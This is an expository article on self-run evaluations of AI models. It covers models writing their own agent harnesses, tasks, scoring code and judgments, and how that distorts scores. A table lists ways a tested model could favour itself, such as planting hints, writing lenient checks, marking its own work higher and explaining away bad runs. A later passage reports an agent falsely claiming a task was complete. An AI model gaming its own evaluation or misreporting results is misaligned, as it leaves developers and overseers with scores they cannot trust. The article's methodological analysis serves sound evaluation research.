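# Evaluating an AI model with a harness it wrote itself

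## The parts of an evaluation and the parts a model may write

In an evaluation of an AI model, someone gives the model tasks, collects what it produces, and applies a rule that turns the results into a score. Developers use these scores to compare models and, for safety evaluations, to help decide whether a new model is fit for release. Every evaluation needs a good deal of software, and AI models now write much of it, sometimes including the software that tests them. Developers have disclosed this practice for safety evaluations too. An evaluation is *self-run* if the tested model wrote, repaired, operated or graded at least one part of it.

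A *model* here means a large language model, a trained network that takes in text and produces text. By itself it can describe a change to a file, but to make the change it needs an *agent harness* (often called a "scaffold"), the program around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and a loop in which to act. At each turn of the loop, the model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file, and the harness carries out the action and returns the result to the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) counts a program as an agent harness only if it has four things: the loop, the tools, a method for choosing what the model sees at each step, and at least one control, such as a cap on tool calls, that works regardless of what the model does.

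A model and its agent harness together make an *agent*. The harness can be small. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, reports that the core of one, mini-SWE-agent, is 100 lines of Python. A current model can write that in one go. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has a much larger harness, with its own terminal interface, permission system and plugins.

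The remaining terms describe the evaluation. A *task* is a single problem with fixed inputs and a success criterion, and a *benchmark* is a collection of tasks with their reference answers and scoring rules. A *grader* decides whether an output is right. It may be a test, a script, a person or a model, and a model used as a grader is called a *judge*. The *score* is the final number, usually the share of tasks passed. The *evaluation harness* is the program that presents the tasks, collects the outputs, grades them and computes the score.

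### One coding task, from prompt to recorded result

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) read the documentation of 57 evaluation harnesses and ran parts of some of them. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, they describe a common sequence of five stages: provisioning, specification, execution, assessment and reporting. SWE-bench is a benchmark that gives an agent real problem reports from public Python projects and asks it to fix the code. A SWE-bench task goes through the five stages as follows.

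Preparing an evaluation involves provisioning and specification. In provisioning, the evaluator installs the software and sets up access to any outside services the test needs. SWE-bench, for example, runs each task in a Docker container, a sealed-off environment that holds the project's code and its dependencies. In specification, the evaluator decides which system to test, on which inputs, and by what standard. For the SWE-bench task sympy-20590, from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, the standard is a set of the project's own tests. Before any agent tries the task, the evaluator can run the harness on the known correct fix, an option that SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* describes. If that fix fails, there is a fault in the grader or the environment.

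The next step is execution. The agent receives the problem report as its prompt, along with a copy of the code. It opens files, tries things and produces a patch, a short text that lists the lines to remove and add. The sample patch in SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* changes a single line so that the function sympify catches one more type of error. With SWE-bench, the agent does all this outside the evaluation harness, which receives only the patch, the model's name and the task's label.

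During assessment, the harness applies the patch to the original code and runs the tests. The patch succeeds only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the ones that used to pass still do. Then, during reporting, the harness writes a result file for the task, the full test output, a log of its own actions, and a summary of the whole run. The summary lists each task as resolved, unresolved or error. An error means the task has no result, for example because the patch did not apply or the container never started.

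Even in this last step, whoever writes the report has to choose whether to count tasks that the harness could not grade. If 60 of 100 tasks end as resolved, 30 as unresolved and 10 as errors, the score is 60% with the errors included and 67% without them.

Other systems arrange the same stages differently. In Harbor, a newer framework for running agents, a task consists of an instruction, an environment and a test script. The script runs in the same environment where the agent has just been working. It must write a number to reward.txt or reward.json, and Harbor uses that number as the result, however the script computed it.

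Graders make two kinds of error. A *false pass* is a wrong output graded as right, and a *false fail* is a right output graded as wrong. These correspond to the false positive and false negative in the *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* contains an example of each error. An agent may report at the end of its run that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation, and a grader that checks only the message will record a false pass. The false fail example is a real case in which METR, an independent evaluator, found that tasks in its own benchmark told agents to reach a stated threshold, while the grading code required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction lost points and did worse than models that ignored it.

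Zhao and colleagues gathered 19,638 bug reports, feature requests and questions that users had filed about evaluation harnesses. After checking Claude Haiku 4.5's labels against their own on a sample, they used the model to pick out the 16,560 issues that concerned running evaluations and sort them by stage and cause. Flawed computation accounted for 8.3% of these issues, but 25.9% of those about assessment, which includes scoring. The counts don't weight issues by severity, and they miss every bug that nobody noticed. The second limitation is serious because a faulty scoring formula tends to return a plausible number and no error message. One harness gave LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model, nearly the maximum score for word overlap with the reference text on every summarisation task in the LongBench benchmark. A user found the bug only by comparing the output with published results.

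### Two programs called a harness

The word "harness" can mean the program a model acts through or the program that grades it. People confuse the two often enough that Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) began with one author's public question about what others meant by the terms. The confusion matters for a self-run evaluation because "the model wrote its own harness" could mean that it wrote either program, and those are very different situations.

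Some notation helps. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agent harnesses on medical tasks, writes an agent as a pair (m, h) of model and agent harness. Running the agent on a task x produces a trajectory τ, the record of the run, and the grader R assigns it a number between 0 and 1:

Y = Rₓ(τ)

The score of an evaluation with n tasks is then usually the average of the n values of Y.

A model that writes its own agent harness chooses h, while the tasks and the grader stay the same. If the average score rises, the agent has produced different trajectories and the same grader has scored them higher. This is ordinary engineering, and the gain can be real, but it belongs to the model and harness together. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, argues for reading all benchmark scores as results for a model and its harness, since the same model behaves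 differently under other tools, retry budgets or rules about what it sees.

A model that writes the evaluation harness can change R or x, so the average can rise without any change in the trajectories. A racing driver who builds her own car may well be faster because of it, but if she also builds the stopwatch, her lap time needs other evidence to support it.

The two are hard to keep apart in practice. Under Anthropic's definition, the evaluation harness also provides instructions and tools, so a single edit to it may change both what the agent does and how the grader marks it. Something similar happened when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. The model first scored 42%. A researcher then found ambiguous task descriptions, tasks with random elements that nobody could have reproduced exactly, and a grader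 that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After these faults were fixed and the model was moved to a less restrictive agent harness, it scored 95%. The grading had plainly been unfair, but because h and R changed together, we can't tell from the two scores alone how much of the 53-point gain came from each.

### The roles a tested model can hold

A model can play at least six roles in its own evaluation. For each role, the table lists what the model controls, an honest mistake it could make, and a change that would favour it. The model might make such a change intentionally, or only because it learned in training that such changes raise scores.

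| Role of the tested model | What it controls | Honest mistake | Change in its own favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the agent | Tools, instructions, memory and stopping rule of the agent harness | A time limit that cuts off runs about to succeed | Instructions that contain hints for the test tasks |
| Author of the tasks | What the test asks, how hard it is, and the reference answers | An instruction that omits a file path the tests rely on | Tasks of a type the model already solves |
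| Author of the scoring code | The rule that turns an output into a pass, a fail or a number | A rounding rule that rejects correct answers | A check that passes almost any output |
| Judge | The verdict on outputs that no simple rule can grade | A misread scoring guide | Higher marks for its own work than for equally good work by others |
| Repairer of the infrastructure | Containers, time limits, retries, stored results | A fix that returns old results for new outputs | Second attempts for failed runs only |
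| Analyst of the results | Which runs count, and what the report claims | Ungraded tasks dropped from the total without notice | Unfavourable runs explained away as technical faults |

Some of these can affect results more than they appear to. Repairing infrastructure can mean changing the software that runs the model, and Zhao and colleagues cite a case in which the choice of that software moved the score of Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, between 0.070 and 0.615. The SWE-bench harness stores results under a label for the run, so an evaluator who submits a new patch under an old label gets the old result back. A model that keeps an evaluation running overnight makes many decisions like these, and few of them will appear in a report.

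A model can also fill a role without writing code. In *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of 85 physical engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted the tasks in seven different agent harnesses. The same model judged the work on the expert-written tasks, item by item, against a scoring guide that the agent never saw. This was a self-run evaluation only because the model served as judge. Tasks can also come from the tested model. Anthropic encourages product managers and salespeople to use Claude Code to contribute evaluation tasks, and if the team then tests a Claude model on them, that model may have written some of the tasks itself.

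Developers give models this work because people are slow and expensive, two drawbacks that Anthropic lists for human graders. An automated evaluation can also put an agent through thousands of tasks, and a person or a model has to write, grade and read them.

### Reliability and validity

Educational testing has long distinguished the *reliability* of a score from its *validity*. The NCME glossary defines reliability as the consistency of scores when someone repeats the measurement. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the score for a particular use. A score can be reliable and lack validity entirely, as a bug that Zhao and colleagues describe shows.

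Hugging Face's Evaluate, a library of scoring functions, contained a function called mean_iou. The name stands for "mean intersection over union", a measure of how well a model has marked out an object in an image. Count the pixels that the model marked correctly (true positives, TP), the pixels it marked by mistake (false positives, FP) and the pixels of the object that it missed (false negatives, FN). For one type of object the correct formula is

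IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

The function left out the false positives and computed TP / (TP + FN). This is a different quantity called recall, the share of the object that the model found.

Suppose that an image has 100 pixels, that 10 of them show a cat, and that a model marks all 100 as cat. That gives 10 true positives, 90 false positives and no false negatives. The true IoU for the cat is 10/100, or 0.10, but the faulty formula gives 10/10, or 1.00. Repeating the calculation on another machine gives 1.00 again, so repetition doesn't reveal that the claim "this model outlines cats accurately" is false. A user found the bug by checking the output against an independent implementation.

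Repeating runs is useful because agents vary from run to run, which is why *PLE* reports the mean of three runs per task. Evaluators could do more of this, since only 22.8% of the harnesses that Zhao and colleagues studied can estimate the uncertainty of a score. But more runs reduce only the random part of the error, so they would not close the gap between 0.10 and 1.00.

The same 1.00 would be good evidence for a different claim, that the model misses no part of the cat. Validity therefore depends on what someone claims the score shows, and a correct formula does not guarantee it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government AI bodies in nine countries and the European Union, calls for evaluators to define in advance what they want to measure and to justify why their tasks measure it. NIST, the US standards institute, observes that claims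 about abilities such as mathematical reasoning often do not match what the benchmark measured. When one model writes both the formula and the sentence reporting the result, the same misunderstanding can affect both, and a rerun will reproduce it.

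## Running a model inside an agent it wrote

A model that writes an agent harness and then attempts tasks inside it is both the *creator*, which wrote the harness, and the *executor*, which runs inside it. Even if people control the tasks and the grader, the model's score combines its skill at building an agent with its skill at working as one. A model could be very good at one and poor at the other.

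The score also depends on the fit between the harness and the executor. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) varied the parts of a small coding harness across four models and found that the same part affected different models differently. A planning step made weaker models more accurate and made stronger models cheaper to run at about the same accuracy. Ready-made tools helped models that were bad at writing shell commands, but models that were good at it worked well with a shell alone and cost much less to run that way. *Self-Harness* (2026), a method for models to revise their own harnesses, is based on the premise that good harness design is specific to a model. If that is right, a creator may do better in its own harness than its skills at writing harnesses and working in them would predict, because it wrote the harness for an executor with its own habits.

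### Building a harness from a seed that scores zero

*HarnessDev* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can write the harness they run in. Its benchmark has two stages, Creation and Evolution. The detailed figures below come from a post about the paper on Daniel Vaughan's blog, *HarnessDev: Can LLMs Build Their Own Scaffolding* (2026). The post dates the paper a week late, so its figures may contain other errors, but they agree with the paper's abstract wherever the two overlap.

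In Creation, each model starts from a few example cases and a *seed*, a minimal program that runs but scores zero on every benchmark. The seed can parse a model's output, keep a register of tools and log what happens, but it has no loop, no rules for using the tools, and no way to track the state of a task or verify a result. It isn't yet an agent harness by de Macedo's definition, and the creator has to turn it into one. Five of the six creators worked in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a comparison of GPT-5.5 with the others is partly a comparison of those two products.

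Wu and colleagues then ran the finished harnesses on 2,207 *held-out* tasks, which were not available during development. The tasks came from five benchmarks in four domains: code, writing, machine-learning experiments, and search. Each benchmark also had a reference score from a mature, human-engineered harness. The table gives the results on four of the benchmarks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as both creator and executor.

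| Benchmark | What it tests | Opus 4.8 in its own harness | Human-engineered reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Pro | Changes to real software projects | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 52.4 | 92.2 |
| EQ-Bench3 | Writing | 84.6 | 83.7 |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions (share in which the agent earns a medal) | 32.9 | 24.0 |

The fifth benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, consists of command-line tasks and has a reference score of 88.8. Overall, Opus came first with 67.8, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 55.6, GPT-5.5 with 55.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 45.2, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max with 44.0 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro with 22.8. The overall reference score was 86.2, which is exactly the average of the four references other than MLE-bench's. The overall score therefore apparently omits MLE-bench, the benchmark on which Opus beat the reference by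 the most.

The blog post lists a single reference for each benchmark, and the model that ran in the reference harness can be the same as at most one of the six creators. For the other creators, the gap between 67.8 and 86.2 includes a difference between two executors as well as between two harnesses, so it can't be attributed entirely to the difference between a model and a human engineer.

Only one of the 18 harnesses that the creators wrote for code tasks saved its progress at regular intervals, which a long run must do to survive an interruption. The number of tokens used (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) also varied a great deal from harness to harness.

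### Swapping in another executor

In all the scores so far, the model that created a harness was also its executor. Wu and colleagues also ran the harnesses with one fixed executor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. With this change, the score for Opus's harnesses on SWE-Pro fell from 69.3% to 33.0%, and the score for Qwen's harnesses on BrowseComp rose from 32.3% to 49.9%.

The blog post mistakenly says that self-evaluation inflated Opus's SWE-Pro score by 36 points. Here, "self-evaluation" means only that the creator ran its own harness, though it is easy to read the term as a model grading its own work. Opus did not grade the results in either condition, and swapping the executor did not change the grading.

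Qwen's result should also have raised doubts. If running a model in its own harness inflated its score, Qwen's score should have fallen too. The post suggests that Qwen had tuned its harness to its own reasoning patterns and that Gemini happened to share them. A simpler explanation is that Gemini is better at searching than Qwen.

A hypothetical example helps show what swapping the executor can and can't reveal. Models A and B each write a harness, and each model then runs in both harnesses on the same tasks with the same grader.

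| Executor | In A's harness | In B's harness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 |
| B | 35 | 50 |

When B replaces A in A's harness, the score falls by 35 points, about as much as Opus's did. All four numbers are correct measurements, and three different quantities can be read off them:

- The *executor effect* is the difference between the rows. A averages 65 across the two harnesses and B averages 42.5, so the effect is 22.5 points in A's favour.
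- The *harness effect* is the difference between the columns. A's harness averages 52.5 and B's averages 55, so the effect is 2.5 points in B's favour.
- The *own-harness advantage* compares the two runs in which a model used its own harness with the two in which it used the other's. The averages are 60 and 47.5, so the advantage is 12.5 points.

If s(m, h) is the score of executor m in harness h, the own-harness advantage is

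[s(A, h_A) + s(B, h_B) − s(A, h_B) − s(B, h_A)] / 2

The 35-point fall is the sum of the executor effect (22.5 points) and the own-harness advantage (12.5 points). The harness effect doesn't contribute, since the harness stays the same. Nearly two thirds of the fall comes only from B being worse at the tasks, and the rest comes from losing the fit between the harness and the model that wrote it.

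Ranking models by their scores in their own harnesses mixes the effects in a different way. A scores 70 and B scores 50, so A leads by 20 points even though its harness is slightly worse. Both models have the own-harness advantage, so it cancels out, and the lead is the executor effect minus the 2.5 points by which B's harness is better.

Dividing the fall this way requires all four scores. Suppose nobody has run A in B's harness. If the missing score is 60, the own-harness advantage is 12.5 points. If it is 85, the own-harness advantage is zero and the executor effect is 35 points. The other three scores, and the fall from 70 to 35, are the same in both cases. HarnessDev reports scores for Opus in Opus's harness and Gemini in both harnesses, but not for Opus in Gemini's. So we can't say how much of the 36-point fall on SWE-Pro comes from Gemini's ability and how much from poor fit.

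Another difficulty is that Gemini was both the fixed executor and one of the six creators. In the invented grid, B's harness beats A's 50 to 35 when B is the fixed executor, but A's beats B's 70 to 60 when A is. If models in HarnessDev also score higher with harnesses they wrote, the comparison under Gemini favors Gemini's harnesses. An executor that had written none of the harnesses would avoid this bias.

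Some experiments have changed the harness but kept the same executor, which gives an idea of how much the harness alone matters. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, with two models. For the same model, pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than noise. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

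Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, found no clear advantage from running a model in its own developer's harness, though people usually expect one. On 80 private tasks, Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in a neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one. Both differences are well within the margin of error.

With harness effects this small, the 36 points seem to come mostly from the difference between Opus and Gemini as executors. This is only a guess, because the harnesses in those experiments were established products. A harness that a model built from a seed and tested only on itself may suit other models much worse. Large effects in opposite directions can also average out to a small one. In Arjmandi's data, Opus did 9.0 points worse in Anthropic's harness on the 61 tasks from software repositories and 23.7 points better on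 the 19 from programming contests. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the pattern.

### Ten rounds of revision

In HarnessDev's second stage, Evolution, each model revised its own harness over ten rounds, using results from a set of tasks it could see. Wu and colleagues then froze the harness and tested it on held-out tasks, again with the creator as executor and separately with Gemini. The blog post reports how many points four creators gained or lost through the revisions.

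| Creator | Visible tasks | Held-out tasks, creator as executor | Held-out tasks, Gemini as executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | +3.0 | +4.44 | +2.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | +5.9 | +3.81 | −10.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +13.4 | +3.17 | −2.38 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +13.9 | +1.43 | −1.11 |

The more a creator gained on the visible tasks, the less it gained on the held-out ones, a pattern that overfitting through repeated revision would produce. The creators were also bad at recognising their best work, since only two of the nine versions they declared final matched the best held-out result that the creator had reached. Of the 64 version changes, 58 altered the execution or control flow (the order in which the agent does things), and only 4 altered how the harness keeps track of state.

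These gains are better evidence about fit than the fall from 69.3% to 33.0%. Each gain compares two versions of a harness under the same executor, so the executor's general ability largely cancels out. The creator gained more from the revisions than Gemini did in all four cases, by 1.7 points for Opus, 2.5 for Qwen, 5.6 for DeepSeek and 14.1 for GPT-5.5, whereas general improvements should have helped both about equally. Three of the four creators' revisions made the harness worse for Gemini. The evidence is still limited, because it covers only four creators and one alternative executor, and the post gives no margins of error for gains that are mostly a few points.

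It is also unclear whether the harness suits GPT-5.5 because GPT-5.5 wrote it. GPT-5.5 wrote the revisions, but it based them on feedback from its own runs. If an executor often skips the tests, any competent editor who reads the logs will add a reminder, which won't help an executor that always runs them. The harness might have become just as specific to GPT-5.5 if another model had read the same logs and written the changes. Testing this requires varying the editor and the executor independently.

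### Varying the editor and the executor separately

In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (May 2026), Lin, Wu and colleagues used seven models as harness editors and six of the same models as executors, which ran inside the edited harnesses. All pairs on a benchmark started from the same harness. The executor attempted a batch of tasks, then the editor read the logs and changed the harness before the next batch. Each task's score came from the harness in place before the editor saw that task's logs, so an edit could not raise the score of the task that prompted it.

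The experiments used three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks; MCP-Atlas, with 500 tasks that require calls to outside services; and SkillsBench, with 86 tasks from 11 domains. On SWE-bench Verified and SkillsBench, the editors could change only the *skills*, which are written procedures that an executor can load when needed. On MCP-Atlas, they could also change the prompt and add to the memory. The table shows the SWE-bench Verified pass rates for three models that served as both editor and executor.

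| Executor | Initial harness | Edited by Opus 4.6 | Edited by Sonnet 4.6 | Edited by Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 76.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 76.0 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 38.0 | 37.8 | 40.0 |

Changing the executor can move the score by almost 40 points, but changing the editor moves it by 2.2 at most. Applying the arithmetic from the invented grid to Opus and Qwen3-235B gives an executor effect of 37.5 points in Opus's favour, an editor effect of 1.1 points in Qwen's favour, and a 0.9-point advantage for running in a harness the model edited itself. That advantage is also 0.9 points for Sonnet and Qwen, but −0.4 for Opus and Sonnet. On MCP-Atlas it is slightly negative for all three pairs. On SkillsBench it ranges from −0.6 to 2.9 points, but a single task there is worth 1.2 points. If models have an advantage in harnesses they edited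 themselves, these data are too noisy to show it.

That does not contradict HarnessDev, because the two experiments made different swaps. When Qwen edited a harness for Opus, it read the logs of Opus's runs. Lin and colleagues scored each pair while its harness was developing, and did not move finished harnesses from one executor to another. HarnessDev did, and GPT-5.5's revised harness lost more than ten points in the move. The two results suggest that a harness becomes specific to a model more through the runs used to develop it than through who writes the code. A more direct test would have one model revise a harness from another's logs, then run the revised harness with both models.

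Lin and colleagues also found that strong models were not much better editors than weak ones. Averaged over the three executors in the table, the gap between the best and the worst editor was at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. On SkillsBench, the best editor was the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, with an average gain of 3.8 points compared with 2.3 for Opus 4.6.

On a task called flink-query, Opus without help left out a step that filters for a certain type of event, and scored 0.67. It scored 1.0 with a skill written by Qwen3.5-9B and also with one written by Opus. The two skills prescribed the same five steps. This may be because reading a log and writing down what went wrong is easier than doing the task.

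Writing most of a harness seems to separate the models more. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models rewrite the code of a very simple harness for one fixed executor, and tested the results on 448 held-out tasks. Each model had to produce one general-purpose harness, whereas models in the Meta-Agent Challenge build agents for specific tasks from scratch. The initial harness scored 29.7. The rewritten ones scored between 35.9 (Gemma-4-31B) and 46.3 (GPT-5.6 Sol), a range of about 10 points. A harness built by people scored 47.5.

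The harnesses in Evo-Bench also improved the scores of other executors, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families. This result is more encouraging than HarnessDev's, perhaps because Evo-Bench uses a general-purpose harness and tasks from several domains. But Huang and colleagues kept only tasks on which generally better harnesses also did better, so an ordinary set of tasks would probably show smaller gains. They selected these tasks using harnesses written by four models, and three of those models then took the top three places in the ranking. This may only reflect how strong the models are, or the selection may have favoured tasks on which their style of harness helps.

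In Lin and colleagues' experiment, gains varied much more between executors than between editors. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained up to 19.3 points from an edited harness, and Opus gained up to 2.6. Opus already solved most of the tasks, so it had less room to improve. The much weaker Qwen3-32B had plenty of room to improve from its initial score of 3.6%, but it gained only 4.4 points.

Qwen3-32B seems to have gained so little because it rarely loaded skills and often failed to follow the ones it loaded. In the SkillsBench logs, it loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus. In one run it named the right skill but put the request inside a larger command, and the environment rejected the whole command as malformed. In another, it loaded a skill for turning an essay into an audiobook, which listed other methods to try if the first failed. The first failed, but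 Qwen3-32B never tried the others and eventually reported the task as complete. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decided that Qwen3-32B had followed the skill in 14% of the runs where it loaded one, compared with 76% for Opus. Sonnet was also one of the models under test, though Lin and colleagues hid the models' names from it.

A bad result for a model in its own harness is therefore hard to interpret. Seed 2.0 Pro scored 22.8 in HarnessDev, which might mean that it wrote bad harnesses, or that it wrote decent ones and then failed to use them.

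### What follows from a score in one's own harness

In an extreme case, the executor may contribute nothing. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Opus 4.8 repeatedly revised a harness for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a tiny model, on simulated household tasks. The harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and reached 100% on the tasks used for the revisions. By then it consisted of fixed rules, such as a table of where each object is usually found, and it never called the model, so any other executor would also have scored 100%. Here one model wrote the harness for another, but the same could happen when a model writes a harness for itself, and the score alone would not show it.

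A same-model score shows how well a model and the harness it wrote perform together on the tested tasks. For example, Opus 4.8 solves 69.3% of SWE-Pro in harnesses that it built from HarnessDev's seed. For someone who wants to know how far a model can get without an agent built by people, this score is the right one to use without correcting for how well the harness fits the model, because the model would have the same fit in real use. The score is also a lower bound on what the model can do. Opus might do much better than 52.4% on BrowseComp in a harness with better search tools.

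"Opus is a better model than Gemini" is a different claim, and testing it requires running both models in the same harness, preferably in several, and ideally in ones that neither model wrote and that nobody developed on either model's runs. Testing "Opus writes better harnesses than Gemini" requires running both models' harnesses with the same executors, preferably several and from other model families. If the ranking of the harnesses changes with the executor, as it does in the invented grid, then neither harness is better in general, and one can report only which harness works better for which model. Even with the same executor and the same score, one harness may use many times more tokens than the other, so a claim that a harness is better also has to state the token budget.

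## Revising a harness against its own score

In HarnessDev, the creators that gained the most on the tasks they could see gained the least on held-out ones. The usual way of revising a harness can produce such a gap by itself. A model runs its harness on some tasks, reads the results, changes the code, runs the tasks again, and keeps the version with the highest score. Anyone who then reports that score is using the same number to select the harness and to evaluate it.

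### The loop in Meta-Harness

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, automated this procedure for the whole program around a model. Their system works as follows:

1. It runs a few existing harnesses on the *search set*, the tasks available during the search. It saves each harness's code, scores and traces (records of prompts, tool calls and outputs) in a folder.
2. A *proposer*, in this case Claude Code running Opus 4.6, looks through the folder with ordinary command-line tools. In the most demanding experiment it read a median of 82 files per round.
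3. The proposer works out why earlier versions failed and writes new ones, each a single Python file.
4. The system checks that each new file has the right interface, runs the executor in it on the search set, and adds the results to the folder.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the system returns the best version. If cost matters too, it returns every version that no other version beats on both cost and accuracy.

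A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. On a text classification problem, the best harness reached 56.7% on the search set when the proposer could read traces, and 41.3% when it had only code and scores. An earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), let coding agents rewrite their own code and test the changes.

Lee and colleagues tested the resulting harnesses in three domains. In text classification, the chosen harness scored 48.6% on a separate test set, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. In olympiad-level mathematics, the harness looked up solved problems to show the executor, which raised accuracy on 200 new problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models. A standard keyword search came within 1.3 points of the harness.

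The third domain, Terminal-Bench 2, used the same 89 command-line tasks for both the search and the final evaluation. In one of these runs, Opus 4.6 was both proposer and executor, so it was revising its own harness. It reached 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a human-engineered harness that the search started from. Lee and colleagues argue that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and that other teams also tune their harnesses on it. They searched the new code for text copied from the tasks, which can reveal memorised answers but not whether the higher score was due to luck.

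### The luck of the best version

Suppose a model writes ten versions of a harness that are all equally good, so that each would solve 50% of an unlimited supply of similar tasks. The loop scores each version on 100 tasks. With a true pass rate p and n tasks, the standard error of a score is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05

or 5 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The best version should therefore score about 50 + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7%. The loop appears to have found an improvement of 7.7 points, but no version is better than any other. With 400 tasks, the apparent improvement would be half as large.

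In practice the errors aren't independent, because every version attempts the same tasks. Suppose every version solves 38 of the 100 tasks, no version solves another 38, and each version has a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 24. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(24 × 0.25), or about 2.4 points, and the best of ten averages about 53.8%. If the 100 tasks are easier than usual, all ten scores rise together, which doesn't favor any one version.

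*Winning by Peeking* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) measured this difference in a program that searches for the best statistical model of a data table. The program scored dozens of candidates on the same test rows and reported the best result. A formula that assumes independent errors predicted inflation of up to 1.30 points, but the measured inflation was 0.27 points. Part of the difference arises because the formula overstates the expected maximum of a few dozen draws, and the rest because sharing test rows correlates the candidates' errors. Agents vary more from run to run than these models do, so sharing test rows may reduce the inflation less for agents.

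Scoring the winning version on 100 new tasks removes the bias. Its luck on the first 100 doesn't carry over, so its expected score on the new ones is 50%. The new score can still be off by 5 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. Once someone uses the new tasks to choose between versions, the winner's score on them is biased too.

A loop that reuses a small set of tasks can greatly inflate its score on them. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four new versions per round. When the loop used 16 questions to choose between versions, the final score on those questions exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

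Reported gains were even less reliable when the starting instruction was already good. In one experiment, a newer Qwen model started with such an instruction and chose between versions using 16 questions. The reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and did not change on the other. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. They studied instructions and short questions, so the exact sizes of these effects may not carry over to agents.

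The 1.7-point lead on Terminal-Bench 2 amounts to one and a half tasks out of 89, and choosing the best of dozens of versions on those same tasks could produce it without any real improvement. The text classification result is much stronger evidence, because the lead there is 7.7 points on questions that were not used in the search.

Another way to avoid the bias is not to select on the score. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) had a model attempt 60 new tasks per round and then edit its own harness while running inside it. The loop accepted any edit that passed a few engineering checks, such as completing a trial run, without comparing scores. After five rounds from a 49-line seed harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had gained 5.0 points on held-out tasks and GLM-5.3 5.3 points, which put them about level with the same models in Codex and Claude Code.

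But this loop also had no way to reject a harmful edit. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, made its harness delete old parts of the conversation when the conversation grew too long. Its runs then took longer because it lacked information it needed. Luna wrongly attributed the longer runs to pointless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Its final score was 9.2 points below the seed's. Comparing scores would probably have stopped some of these edits, so selecting edits by score is worthwhile as long as the final score comes from tasks that weren't used for selection.

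### Revision compared with plain repetition

A revised harness, or the loop that produced it, can also score higher because it makes more attempts at each task. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticized the usual way of testing these loops. Earlier studies did not compare them with simpler ways of using the same number of attempts, and they searched for better harnesses with feedback from the same benchmark on which they reported the final result.

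Answering the first objection requires a *matched-budget baseline*. A loop that tests five versions of a harness attempts every task five times, so it should be compared with an agent that also gets five attempts but keeps its original harness. Wang and colleagues compared four ways of using five attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which corrects 28 of the 89 tasks. The models were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and each revised its own harness. The table gives averages over the three models.

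| Method | What changes between attempts | Score when the agent has no access to the tests | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts, with test feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | Nothing | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | The solution | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | One harness shared by all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | A separate harness for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

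A single attempt in the original harness scored about 68%. Without the tests, the models had to judge their own work, and revising the shared harness made their results slightly worse. Parallel sampling, in which a model makes five independent attempts and picks the one it thinks best, helped all three models.

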